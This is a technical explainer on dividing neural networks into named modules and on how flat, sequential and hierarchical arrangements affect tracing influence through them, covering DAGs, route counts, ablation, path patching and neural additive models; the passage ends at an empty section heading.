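# Building neural networks from named modules: flat, sequential and hierarchical arrangements and what they let a reader trace

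## What it means to divide a network into named modules

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called parameters or weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to each sum. A training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs come close to the right answers on a large set of examples.

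A person can follow any single step of this arithmetic, but there are too many steps, and most of them correspond to nothing a person has a word for. One layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs already has a million weights. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict standard of transparency called simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Large networks fall far short of this standard. Lipton pointed out that simpler kinds of model also fail it once they are big enough, and that a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact network.

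Designers build a network from named modules to reduce what a reader has to follow. They divide the work into a few jobs that people already have words for, give each job its own part of the network, and decide in advance which parts pass results to which. In *A Field Guide to Scientific XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence), Quinn, Gupta and colleagues (2021) set out this principle for bioinformatics researchers, who often want a model in order to learn something about nature. Even an accurate prediction is of limited use for that if nobody can explain it.

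### A video classifier in three parts

One of their examples comes from computer vision: one module recognizes an object's appearance, another its motion, and the network combines the two for a final prediction. Some invented details make it concrete. Suppose the network must label short clips as walking, running or cycling. Part $A$ receives one still frame and outputs a few scores, for "bicycle", "person" and "road". Part $M$ receives the differences between successive frames and outputs a speed and a rhythm. Part $C$ receives those two short lists, and nothing else, and outputs the label:

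$$a = A(\text{frame}), \qquad m = M(\text{differences}), \qquad \text{label} = C(a, m)$$

Each of these parts is a module, meaning a part of a network with its own parameters, defined inputs and a defined output. An interface is the set of values that one module passes to another, so the list $a$ is the interface between $A$ and $C$. The arrangement is the pattern of connections, in which $A$ and $M$ both feed $C$ but not each other. The designers give $A$ and $M$ the names "appearance" and "motion" to say which concept each module is responsible for.

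If the network labels a cyclist as a runner, an engineer can check five numbers before looking at any weights. A low bicycle score means the fault is probably in $A$. If all five numbers look right, $C$ may have combined them badly.

The name is the weakest of these ingredients, since the arithmetic would be the same if $A$ were called "module 1". The architecture guarantees that the clip can affect the label only through $a$ and $m$, but not that $m$ describes only motion. The outline of a moving bicycle survives in the differences between frames, so training could well encode some information about appearance in the numbers called speed and rhythm. Only tests on the trained network can settle whether the names are misleading in this way.

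### Modularity among four design concepts

Quinn and colleagues use "modularity" for architectures that split the "total information" in a large model among smaller, simpler parts. The modules stand for abstractions, and an analyst traces the relationships between them much as one would trace the relationship between two measured quantities. "Total information" is a loose term because the guide proposes no way to measure it, so the useful part of the definition is the tracing of relationships between concepts.

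Modularity is one of four concepts in the guide's taxonomy, which groups design choices by the source of opacity they address. Two deal with the data. Feature engineering turns raw inputs into meaningful ones, for instance by summing the activity of all the genes in a biological pathway into one score. Localization lets the model weigh its inputs differently from one sample to the next, so each sample can have its own explanation. The other two deal with the model. Constraint limits the values or connections of the weights, for instance by setting most of them to zero. Modularity changes the architecture when such limits are not enough. Designers are expected to combine several of these concepts.

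All four belong to what the guide calls model-specific transparency, where the model itself is built to be readable. The usual alternative is to train whatever network predicts best and then run a separate algorithm to explain it. Quinn and colleagues concede that this is far more convenient, since a transparent model takes more time and skill to build and its design may be a research project of its own. But they object that small changes in the data can alter after-the-fact explanations, so these may not work as expected.

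Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found no universally agreed definition of modularity, so they used a minimal one. Under this definition, a thing is modular if it can be broken down into sub-entities. Nearly every neural network qualifies, because a single layer and an entire network both count as modules.

Sun and Guyon make a more helpful distinction between task modularity, which divides the objective into sub-objectives, and model modularity, which divides the architecture into identifiable parts. A standard image network has model modularity because it is a long stack of similar blocks, but typically no block has a sub-task of its own. In a network of named modules, the designers have tried to give each part of the task its own part of the architecture. Sun and Guyon expect task modularity to help interpretability when it is paired with model modularity.

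### Hard and soft modularity

The boundary between two modules can either block connections or only discourage them. In hard modularity, the architecture fixes the boundary. In the video classifier, for example, no weight connects the inside of $M$ to the inside of $A$, and training cannot create one.

In soft modularity the connections exist and a training penalty discourages their use. One could start with a single network that receives frames and differences together, mark half of its neurons (the small units that make up a layer) for appearance and half for motion, and train it to minimize

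$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum |w_{\text{cross}}|$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the errors on the labels, the sum runs over the weights that cross between the halves, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Training will keep a crossing weight whenever it reduces the errors by more than it costs. The designer therefore cannot read the degree of separation off the blueprint, and has to measure it in the finished network.

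*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) cites Brain-Inspired Modular Training, a method by Liu and colleagues that encourages modularity by penalising connections during training. Liu and colleagues reported more modularity and better interpretability with a slight loss of performance, though only on small tasks.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) describes networks that became modular under a less direct pressure. The researchers trained networks on a "what" task and a "where" task together, required neuron activity to be zero or positive, and penalized large weights and activities as a stand-in for the energy a brain uses. The neurons separated into two groups, one for each task. Networks without these constraints still encoded both kinds of information, but each neuron responded to a mixture of the two.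 The penalty had no terms for objects or places, so the separation came from the tasks and the pressure to keep weights and activities small.

Other work uses "hard" and "soft" differently. For Sun and Guyon, a hard division has parts that do not overlap. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) applies the words to routing, the mechanism that selects modules for each input. Hard routing activates only some modules, while soft routing blends all of them according to continuous scores.

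### Directed acyclic graphs

Describing an arrangement precisely requires a little graph theory. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. In a directed graph, each line is an arrow. A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a directed graph in which no route along the arrows returns to its starting point.

In the graph of a network of modules, each point is a module, and an arrow from one module to another means that the second receives the output of the first. The video classifier has three points and two arrows, $A \to C$ and $M \to C$. Adding an arrow $C \to M$ would make the graph cyclic, because $M$ could not run without the label and $C$ could not produce the label without the output of $M$.

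In a DAG this deadlock cannot happen. Start at any module and walk backwards along the arrows. The walk can never come to the same module twice, since that would mean a loop, and the number of modules is finite, so it must end at a module that waits for no other. Run that one, cross it off, and repeat with those that remain. Every DAG therefore has at least one order in which each module runs after everything it depends on, and a reader can go through the network in that order. (Some networks do feed their outputs back in, one time step later. Draw a separate copy of the module for each time step and the loop disappears.)

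In a diagram of the modules, missing arrows are more informative than drawn ones. If no path of arrows leads from one module to another, the first cannot affect the second. A drawn arrow shows only that an influence is possible, and training may leave that connection unused.

Quinn and colleagues name three arrangements: flat (independent modules), sequential (each module builds on all the earlier ones) and hierarchical (some modules build on others). They note that all three are directed acyclic graphs (DAGs). Sun and Guyon likewise treat chains, parallel ensembles and trees as special cases of a DAG. Scientists also use DAGs to record what causes what, which is why Quinn and colleagues suggest that known causal structure can guide the arrangement of modules. Although the two kinds of graph look identical, an arrow between modules represents numbers passing from one part of a program to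 another, not a cause in nature.

### Designing from the top down

Quinn and colleagues choose modules using "model retrosynthesis", a method borrowed from organic chemistry. A chemist plans a synthesis by working backwards from the target molecule to materials that are easy to obtain. The designer of a network similarly works backwards from the prediction task to arrive at the modules.

The first stage, which they call top-down, goes like this:

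1. Ask which processes, in terms a person can understand, contribute to the prediction, and split the task into sub-tasks accordingly.
2. Give each sub-task a module.
3. Draw the graph that relates the modules, and choose the operations that combine them: addition, subtraction, multiplication or something more complex.

The choice of operation in the third step matters as much as the arrows. If $C$ adds a score from $A$ to a score from $M$, a reader can say how much each contributed to the label. If $C$ is itself a deep network, the reader can no longer separate the contributions this simply, even though the graph looks the same.

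In a second, bottom-up stage, the designer fills in each module and makes sure that its inputs are meaningful. If a module turns out to be too complicated, the designer goes back and splits it further. For the write-up, the guide proposes a template with a row for each module, listing its objective, its inputs and outputs, and the reasons for its design.

Sun and Guyon illustrate the possible benefit of a good split with the example of an artificial agent that must learn to manufacture something by purchasing raw material, forging parts and assembling them. If the product fails because the material was bad, only the purchasing stage needs to change.

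The third step leaves many choices. Three modules form three pairs, and each pair can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which makes 27 graphs. Two of these are cycles, and the other 25 are DAGs. Four modules allow 543 DAGs. Known causal structure can narrow the choice, but where there is none, Quinn and colleagues say the analyst may have to guess.

The guide also acknowledges that many problems have several equally valid arrangements. Its worked example is a two-module model that predicts health outcomes from gut bacteria, and it says the modules could be merged into one. It advises designers to use the arrangement that most helps them understand the problem and explain the solution to others. This is sensible advice about communication, but a network can meet that standard before anyone has trained it, and the guide reports no experiment that compares arrangements. Two teams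 could follow the advice faithfully and still divide the same task differently.

### Where to put the boundaries

Older work offers criteria that depend less on the designer's taste. In *The architecture of complexity*, the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon (1962) argued that complex systems tend to be hierarchies of subsystems. He called many of them "nearly decomposable" because interactions between subsystems are weak compared with those inside them, though not negligible.

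Simon's illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room evens out within a few hours, almost independently of its neighbours, and the whole building evens out within a few days. Once the rooms have settled, one thermometer per room is enough to describe what happens next. Similarly, a module's interface in a network is supposed to provide a short summary that lets a reader ignore the detail inside the module.

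Real systems may not fit this assumption. Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, thought it "a little optimistic", because the connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. His objection applies to soft modularity, since a small weight between modules can have a large effect if later layers amplify the signal. Simon left open how far the world is hierarchical, and how far it only looks that way because people fail to notice the parts that are not.

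David Parnas, a software engineer, proposed another criterion in 1972, now known as information hiding. He compared two ways of dividing up a program that produces an alphabetical index. In the first, each processing step was a module. In the second, each module hid one design decision from the others, such as how the program stores lines of text in memory. Changing the storage format required rewriting every module in the first version but only one in the second.

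This kind of hiding is harder in neural networks. Training $A$ and $C$ together fits $C$ to the quirks of the scores from $A$. A replacement for $A$ with the same list of outputs may then fail, because $C$ depends on quirks that the interface doesn't specify.

The criterion closest to naming is Lipton's decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Named modules meet a weaker requirement, since only the modules and the values between them need an explanation, and the weights inside can remain obscure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of readable models, still uses Lipton's scheme but defines the requirement as being able to analyze the components independently. A module could meet either version of the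 requirement without meeting the other.

Lipton warned against trusting decomposability blindly. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. The same caution should apply to modules, because the meaning of one module's output may depend on which other modules the designers included.

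### Modules that people design, find or reuse

The approaches described so far name the modules before training the network. Other researchers start with an ordinary trained network, sort its neurons into groups, and then study what each group does. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, describes grouping neurons either by their pattern of weights or by how they respond to inputs and relate to outputs. It judged that these methods had had "very limited success" in dividing networks into many distinct parts. Studies of small individual "circuits" had done better, but mostly on toy models and with a great deal of expert labour.

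Some modular structure appears without anyone designing it. Pfeiffer and colleagues list several studies that found clusters of related neurons in ordinary networks, particularly after training on several tasks at once. But they also cite Csordás and colleagues (2021), who found that networks tended not to reuse a sub-network for similar sub-tasks or combine it with others into more complex functions. The clusters also depend on how neurons are grouped. Lange and colleagues (2022) found that grouping neurons by their relation to the input gives different clusters from grouping them by their relation to the output.

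With hard modularity, a reader can be certain of the boundaries between modules and only the names are in question, but when groups are found after training, both the boundaries and the names are hypotheses.

Many networks also have modules that were not designed to make them easier to understand. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) distinguishes modularity, which lets engineers replace or alter a component, from reusability, which lets them use a proven component again, such as an existing object detector in a video system. It notes that neither was a focus of the literature on explanation. Much of the modular work that Pfeiffer and colleagues survey aims for transfer and efficiency. For example, engineers can train one small add-on for the Guaraní language and another for parsing sentences, then combine them to parse Guaraní without labelled examples of that task. These add-ons also have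 names, but the name "Guaraní" only tells a reader what the add-on is for, not what its output values mean.

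## How the arrangement determines what can be traced

Traceability is how far a reader can follow an input's influence through a network's modules to the output. If changing one input changes the output, tracing the influence means finding which modules carried it and how much each contributed. The arrangement limits traceability in two ways. The connections between modules determine how many routes the influence could have taken, and the operations where routes meet determine whether anyone can separate their contributions.

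### The three arrangements as graphs

If we number the modules $M_1$ to $M_k$ in an order in which the network can run them, every arrow points from a lower number to a higher one. There can be at most $k(k-1)/2$ arrows, one for each pair of modules. Quinn and colleagues call an arrangement flat if it has none of these arrows, sequential if it has all of them, and hierarchical if it has some but not all.

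Ten modules have 45 possible arrows between them and therefore $2^{45}$ possible graphs, about 35 trillion, of which one is flat and one has every arrow. The word "hierarchical" is not very informative unless it is defined more narrowly, usually as a tree in which each module passes its output to exactly one other. Quinn and colleagues describe a sequence as a special type of hierarchy, so their sequential and hierarchical classes overlap.

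"Sequential" is ambiguous too. The guide's worked example is DeepCoDA, the gut bacteria model, in which one module computes ratios between bacteria and passes them to a module that weights them for each patient. With two modules there is only one possible arrow, so DeepCoDA is both a chain, where each module reads only the one directly before it, and a fully connected sequence, where each module can read all earlier ones. From three modules on, the two differ:

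- The chain has two arrows, $M_1 \to M_2$ and $M_2 \to M_3$.
- The fully connected sequence also has $M_1 \to M_3$.

The extra arrow makes $M_1$ a fork (it feeds two modules) and $M_3$ a collider (it takes input from two). Quinn and colleagues note that DeepCoDA's graph has no forks or colliders, so it could be a chain of any length but not a fully connected sequence of three or more modules. Their other example is an image network that detects objects, extracts their features and then classifies them. It could be a chain or fully connected, depending on whether the classifier receives only the features or the detected objects as well.

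Boosting, which the guide also lists as sequential, is harder to classify. Each new model learns to correct the earlier models' errors, so the order matters during training. In the usual form, though, every trained model takes the original inputs and the prediction is the sum of the models' outputs, so the finished graph is flat.

The border between flat and hierarchical arrangements is unclear, because a flat arrangement still needs a step that combines its modules' outputs. Plain addition has no parameters, so it does not count as a module. In the video classifier, however, part $C$ combines the appearance and motion outputs using its own weights, so strictly speaking the three parts form a small tree.

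### Counting routes

A route is a path along the arrows from the network's input to its output. A reader can count the routes by writing a 1 at the input, then going through the modules in order and writing beside each one the sum of the numbers at everything it takes input from. The number at the output is the count.

What a reader can trace depends on which modules read the raw input and which feed the output. In the flat arrangement below, every module does both. In the chain and the fully connected sequence, only $M_1$ reads the input and only $M_{10}$ gives the output. In the tree, eight leaves read the input, and later modules merge the results in pairs until one module remains.

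| Arrangement | Modules | Arrows between modules | Routes | Routes through a single module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Chain | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Fully connected sequence | 10 | 45 | 256 | 256 for the first and last, 128 for the others |
| Binary tree with eight leaves | 15 | 14 | 8 | 1 for a leaf, then 2, 4 and 8 towards the root |

In the fully connected sequence, the number of routes from $M_1$ to each module runs 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling until it reaches 256 at $M_{10}$. Every route must pass through $M_1$ and $M_{10}$ but can visit or skip each of the eight modules between them, which gives $2^8$ routes. An eleventh module would double the count, while adding one route to the flat arrangement and none to the chain.

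Fewer routes do not always mean less work for the reader. The chain has only one route, but it runs through ten transformations, while each route in the tree runs through four.

In *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016) built image classifiers called DenseNets, which are fully connected sequences in which each layer receives the outputs of all the layers before it. They give the number of connections among $L$ layers as $L(L+1)/2$, which is $L$ more than the formula above because they include the connections from the input. They wanted to improve the flow of information and make training easier, and they did not assign concepts to the layers.

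### The transformer as a fully connected sequence

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has the same pattern of connections in a less obvious form. It is a stack of blocks, and each block adds its output to a shared running sum instead of handing it only to the next block. If $x_0$ is the list of numbers that represents the input and $f_\ell$ is the computation inside block $\ell$, then

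$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(x_{\ell-1})$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. Since it contains the input and everything that earlier blocks have added, each block can read all its predecessors. Written out for two blocks,

$$x_2 = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2\big(x_0 + f_1(x_0)\big)$$

The input appears four times, once for each route: past both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. An influence can pass through or bypass each block, so $L$ blocks give $2^L$ routes. Ten blocks give 1,024 routes, compared with 256 for the ten modules in the table, because here every block can also receive the input directly and feed the output directly.

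*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) counts the routes through residual networks, image classifiers that use the same kind of running sum. It also measures how much of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, comes through routes of different lengths. In a network with 54 blocks, almost all of the gradient came through routes that passed through 5 to 17 blocks. These were only 0.45% of the $2^{54}$ routes, but that is still about 80 trillion.

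The number of routes also depends on how finely one divides the network. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that each transformer block has two sub-layers that write to the sum separately. Counting sub-layers therefore gives $2^{2L}$ routes. One of the two, the attention sub-layer, consists of several "heads", which move information between positions in the text. Elhage and colleagues describe the heads in a layer as independent and additive. This flat arrangement within a layer may be why Quinn and colleagues mention transformers under flat modules, although the blocks form a fully connected sequence.

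When modules add their outputs to a running sum, tracing is harder than the graph suggests, because earlier outputs are still present but "no longer individually addressable", as *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) puts it. A DenseNet layer instead receives earlier outputs side by side, so an engineer can see which weights apply to each one.

Some recent models replace the plain sum with a weighted one. In the version that *Depth Memory* (2026) describes, which comes from the Kimi Team, layer $\ell$ reads

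$$a_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{\ell,i}\, v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the input, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{\ell,i}$ are positive and sum to 1. This puts a number on every arrow. It is not yet a measure of influence, because a small weight on a large $v_i$ can matter more than a large weight on a small one, and the layer may ignore much of what it receives. Storing every output also takes memory. The language model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) therefore adds up outputs in groups of eight sub-layers and weights the groups, so the sources within a finished group are mixed together again.

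### What a missing arrow guarantees

A chain of three modules computes $y = M_3(M_2(M_1(x)))$. If two inputs produce the same values at the interface between $M_2$ and $M_3$, they produce the same output, however differently $M_1$ responded to them. If that interface can take only eight values, $M_3$ can produce at most eight different outputs. A reader who knows the value at the interface can explain the rest of the computation without looking at $M_1$ or $M_2$.

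If $M_1$ feeds $M_3$ directly, as well as $M_2$, a reader needs the outputs of both earlier modules to explain $M_3$. In a fully connected sequence of ten, a reader needs the outputs of all of the first five modules to explain what $M_6$ to $M_{10}$ do. In a tree, each branch delivers its result through a single interface, so a reader can check the branches separately.

Adding an interface need not change the number of routes. Huang and colleagues divide a DenseNet into several densely connected blocks, with a transition layer between one block and the next. Every route crosses the transition layers, so the whole network is a chain of fully connected sequences. It has as many routes as it would if the connections ran straight across the block boundaries, but an engineer can inspect everything that passes through a transition layer.

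By this standard the running sum in a transformer, called the residual stream, is also an interface, because everything that passes from earlier blocks to later ones goes through it. If each block and its bypass count as one module, the transformer is a chain with a single route. Both graphs are correct. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) note in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that one can represent the same computation at different levels of detail by splitting or merging points in the graph. The guarantee holds for this chain, but it hardly helps the reader because the interface is so large. Elhage and colleagues put the residual stream at hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions for each position in the text, with the contributions of all the blocks superimposed.

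Even when interfaces are small, modules can be related in ways the graph doesn't show. Two modules in a flat arrangement can have strongly correlated outputs just because they read the same input. Modules with no arrow between them still influence each other's weights during training, because all of them are adjusted to reduce the same errors. The graph also doesn't prevent leakage, where an interface carries more information than its name suggests.

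### Direct and indirect effects

Where several routes lead to the output, a reader will want to divide the total effect among them. A small example has an arrow from $M_1$ to $M_2$ and an output that reads both:

$$M_1 = x, \qquad M_2 = 2M_1, \qquad y = 3M_2 + M_1$$

Raise $x$ from 0 to 1. $M_1$ goes from 0 to 1, $M_2$ from 0 to 2, and $y$ from 0 to 7. To split the 7, treat $y$ as a function of the two values it reads, $y(m_1, m_2) = 3m_2 + m_1$, and change one at a time:

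$$\text{direct} = y(1,0) - y(0,0) = 1$$
$$\text{indirect} = y(0,2) - y(0,0) = 6$$

The direct effect of 1 is the change in the output when it is computed from the new $M_1$ and the old $M_2$. The indirect effect of 6 is the change when $M_2$ is recomputed from the new $M_1$, but the output still uses the old $M_1$ directly. The two add up to the total effect.

Pearl (2013) developed these definitions in *Direct and Indirect Effects* for questions in medicine and law, such as whether an employer's decisions depend on an applicant's sex directly or only through qualifications. Such effects are hard to measure in people. The indirect effect of a drug, for example, involves giving an untreated patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken under treatment, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Much of the paper is about when data can substitute for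 this impossible experiment. The experiment is possible in a neural network, because an engineer can run the same input twice and set any internal value by hand.

### When contributions don't add up

The split into 6 and 1 works because the example is linear. If instead $y = M_1 \times M_2$, with $M_1 = 2$ and $M_2 = 3$, the output is 6. Setting only $M_1$ to zero reduces the output to 0, a loss of 6, and setting only $M_2$ to zero does the same. The two losses sum to 12, twice the output that was to be split between the modules.

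Starting with both modules at zero and switching on only one gives a different answer. The output stays at 0 with either $M_1$ or $M_2$ alone, so the separate gains sum to 0. Averaging each module's gain and loss would credit each with 3, for a total of 6, but this split is an accounting convention. The output comes from the combination, and nothing in the network determines how much of it belongs to $M_1$.

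Pearl gives an example of the same kind, in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated and the treatment works only with aspirin. If aspirin stays at its untreated level of zero, the treatment does nothing, so its direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone doesn't help either, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treated patient recovers. In linear models, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. For other models, Pearl's general result is that the total effect equals the direct effect of a change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change.

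The effects measured by removing modules one at a time can also add up to too little. If $y$ is the larger of $M_1$ and $M_2$, and both equal 5, removing either one leaves $y$ at 5, so the two measured effects sum to 0.

None of these formulas for $y$ requires the two modules to read each other, so the problem arises in flat arrangements too. Quinn and colleagues give the example $y = x + xz$, where $z$ has no influence when $x$ is zero and a large influence when $x$ is large.

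### What ablation can show

Ablation means removing a module, or fixing its output to a neutral value, to see what changes. It shows whether the rest of the network, as trained, can work without that module's output. The arrangement strongly affects what a reader can conclude about the module from the result.

Veit and colleagues deleted layers from two kinds of trained image classifier. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which is a plain chain, reduced its performance to chance. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, deleting a single block usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the image had a modest effect. Veit and colleagues explain the contrast by counting the routes through each network. Deleting a block from a residual network leaves half its routes intact, whereas a chain has only one route, which any deletion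 breaks. With ten blocks deleted, $2^{44}$ routes remained in the residual network and its error rate was about 20%, compared with about 6% for the complete network.

Neither result helps much in tracing what an individual layer does. Every layer in the chain looks indispensable, partly because the next layer receives values unlike any it received in training. In the residual network, hardly any block looks important, although together the blocks clearly carry out the network's computation.

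Choosing a neutral value is also difficult. In the video classifier, setting the speed score to zero doesn't remove module $M$'s information, because $M$ would also output zero for someone standing still. Using the average over many inputs avoids this extreme, but the average still conveys a speed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list both options and a third, taking the value from a different input.

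### What substitution can show

That third option is substitution, which researchers usually call activation patching. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that should give different answers and stores all the internal values. The researcher then reruns one of the inputs with a single internal value replaced by its counterpart from the other run, and checks whether the answer changes.

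For the video classifier, an engineer could run a clip of a cyclist and a clip of a runner, then rerun the cyclist clip with the runner's motion scores. If the label changes to "running", the difference in those scores was enough to change the answer for this pair of clips. Each interface now contains values that the network produces, but the combination may still be unfamiliar, because a bicycle with a runner's rhythm is rare in the training data.

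Substitution shows what difference a module's output makes between two particular inputs, but not how that effect passes through later modules. In the linear example, replacing the output of $M_1$ changes $y$ by 7, and a reader can't tell from that number alone that most of the effect goes through $M_2$.

### What route-by-route analysis can show

To separate the routes, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy any part of the graph whose output has several readers, so that each reader has its own copy. They continue until every route starts from a separate copy of the input. A network with two residual layers then becomes

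$$f_2\big(f_1(x_d) + x_c\big) + f_1(x_b) + x_a$$

When all four places have the same input, this gives the original output. Replacing $x_d$ alone tests the route through both layers and leaves the other three routes unchanged. In the linear example, the output and $M_2$ would each get their own copy of $M_1$, and replacing one copy at a time would give the 6 and the 1. This method, called path patching, can express any claim about modules as a claim about all the routes through them, but not every claim about routes can be expressed as a claim about modules.

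Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a known explanation of how language models continue repeated text. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can predict "athan" by finding the earlier "N" and copying what came next. Elhage and colleagues had described a minimal mechanism for this. A head in the first layer labels each piece of text with the piece before it, and an "induction head" in the second layer uses the labels to find what to copy. In a transformer with two layers of eight heads, the routes in this explanation accounted for 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction errors. A score of 0% means the explanation is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means it reproduces the model's error on every example. Including more routes through the first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%. The explanation had identified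 real routes, but the trained network also used many others.

Testing every route separately is impractical in a large network, so researchers group routes. Elhage and colleagues grouped them by the number of heads they pass through, and found that routes through two heads contributed little in a small two-layer model. They held each head's attention pattern fixed, so this result covers only the content that heads pass along. First-layer heads could still affect the output by changing where second-layer heads attend, which is how induction heads work.

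Whether a route counts as direct also depends on the graph. When *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) measures the direct effect of one head on another in a language model, it holds the other heads at their original values but recalculates the feed-forward sub-layers. An influence that passes through a feed-forward sub-layer therefore counts as direct, though it would count as indirect if the graph included those sub-layers as modules.

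Grouping does not solve the problem of multiplication either. The routes through $x_c$ and $x_d$ meet inside $f_2$, and if $f_2$ is nonlinear, the effects of replacing $x_c$ and $x_d$ separately may not add up to the effect of replacing both. Replacing both together correctly measures their combined effect, but not how much each contributes.

Even a complete list of the important routes would not show what the modules on them compute. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a result by Méloux and colleagues that the same parts of a network can fit several algorithms and the same algorithm can fit different parts. To test their own method for comparing networks, Sun and Toneva built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six procedures, four based on sorting and two on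 counting, and every network was at least 96% accurate. A module labelled "sort" could therefore be counting instead, even if it lies on the routes its designers intended and the network gives the right answers.

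## Flat arrangements: modules that work side by side

A flat arrangement is easiest to trace when the network simply adds up its modules' outputs. If each of $k$ modules reads a single input feature, the network computes

$$y = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

where $b$ is a constant and $f_i(x_i)$ is the contribution of feature $i$. Statisticians have used this form, the generalized additive model, since the 1980s.

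Suppose such a model estimates house prices in thousands of dollars. The constant is 200, and three modules read the local income, the age of the building and the distance to the coast. For one house they output +60, −15 and +20:

$$y = 200 + 60 - 15 + 20 = 265$$

Setting the age module's output to zero raises the estimate by 15, to 280, and the increase would be 15 whatever the other two modules had output. The effects of removing modules one at a time therefore add up to 65, the full difference between 200 and 265. This does not hold when outputs are combined by multiplying them or by taking the larger of two values.

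The −15 still needs a reference point, because adding any constant to one module and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025, *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*). The usual remedy is to subtract each module's average over the training data and add the sum of those averages to $b$. The −15 then means that this building's age lowers its prediction by 15 relative to the average prediction for the training data.

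For yes-or-no predictions, the contributions usually add up to log-odds, which a final step converts to a probability. A contribution of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 95% only to 98%. The sum is still exact, but a reader can't convert one contribution into percentage points without knowing the sum of the others.

### One network per feature

Early additive models represented each $f_i$ as a smooth curve, and later ones built it from decision trees. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) gave each feature its own small neural network and trained all the networks together. Some networks had three hidden layers, and others had a single layer of 1,024 units that multiply their input by $e^w$ instead of $w$, so a small change in a weight can produce a very steep slope. Agarwal and colleagues introduced these units because ordinary networks tended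 to smooth over sudden jumps like those they saw in medical data.

A graph of such a module's output against its input shows everything the module does, so a reader doesn't need to look at the weights. In a model of credit scores, Agarwal and colleagues could list each module's contribution for two applicants side by side. The applicant with the high score gained points from a long credit history, while the other lost points for frequent use of credit and heavy instalment debt.

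The names of these modules are more reliable than "motion" was in the video classifier, because a longitude module receives only longitude, but the module's contribution is harder to interpret. In the model of Californian house prices, the longitude graph jumps near the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles. Redding, an inland city about 300 km north of San Francisco, gets the same contribution as San Francisco because the two cities have almost the same longitude. The latitude module has to correct for this, and it must apply the same correction to every other place on Redding's latitude.

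A model can also be additive without having a separate module for each feature. Zhang and colleagues describe the Neural Basis Model, in which all features share one set of basic curves and each feature mixes them in its own proportions. A reader can still plot one curve per feature, but retraining a shared curve changes the contribution of every feature that uses it.

### What it costs to rule out interactions

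Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as with longitude and latitude. A sum of single-feature modules cannot represent this. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses by comparing their models with unrestricted networks on four datasets. On two of them the scores were almost the same, on a scale where 1 is perfect: their models scored 0.830 against 0.832 for predicting deaths in intensive care, and 0.980 against 0.978 for detecting financial fraud. But their models' typical error was 5% larger for credit scores and 14% larger for Californian house prices (0.562 against 0.492). A linear model had a much larger error on house prices, at 0.728.

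Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, used a training penalty to remove interactions gradually from an ordinary network. With two features, the penalty takes two examples, $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$, and computes

$$Q = f(a,b) - f(a',b) - f(a,b') + f(a',b')$$

If $f$ is a sum of single-feature functions, the terms cancel and $Q$ is zero. If $f$ multiplies its inputs, the examples $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ give $Q = 1$. Training minimizes the prediction errors plus $\lambda$ times the average of $Q^2$.

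On Californian house prices, a small penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the typical error from about \$61,000 to \$61,500. Removing nearly all of the interaction raised the error to about \$69,000, so most of the accuracy this network gained from interaction came from the small part that the penalty had left. Di Cecco also reports that every kind of additive model beat the unrestricted network on three clinical datasets.

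Despite the 91% figure, Di Cecco stresses that the remaining network has small interactions of every kind, spread throughout, so it can't be described as a sum plus a short list of interactions. A reader needs boundaries in the architecture to know which features interact.

### Blocks that read a few features each

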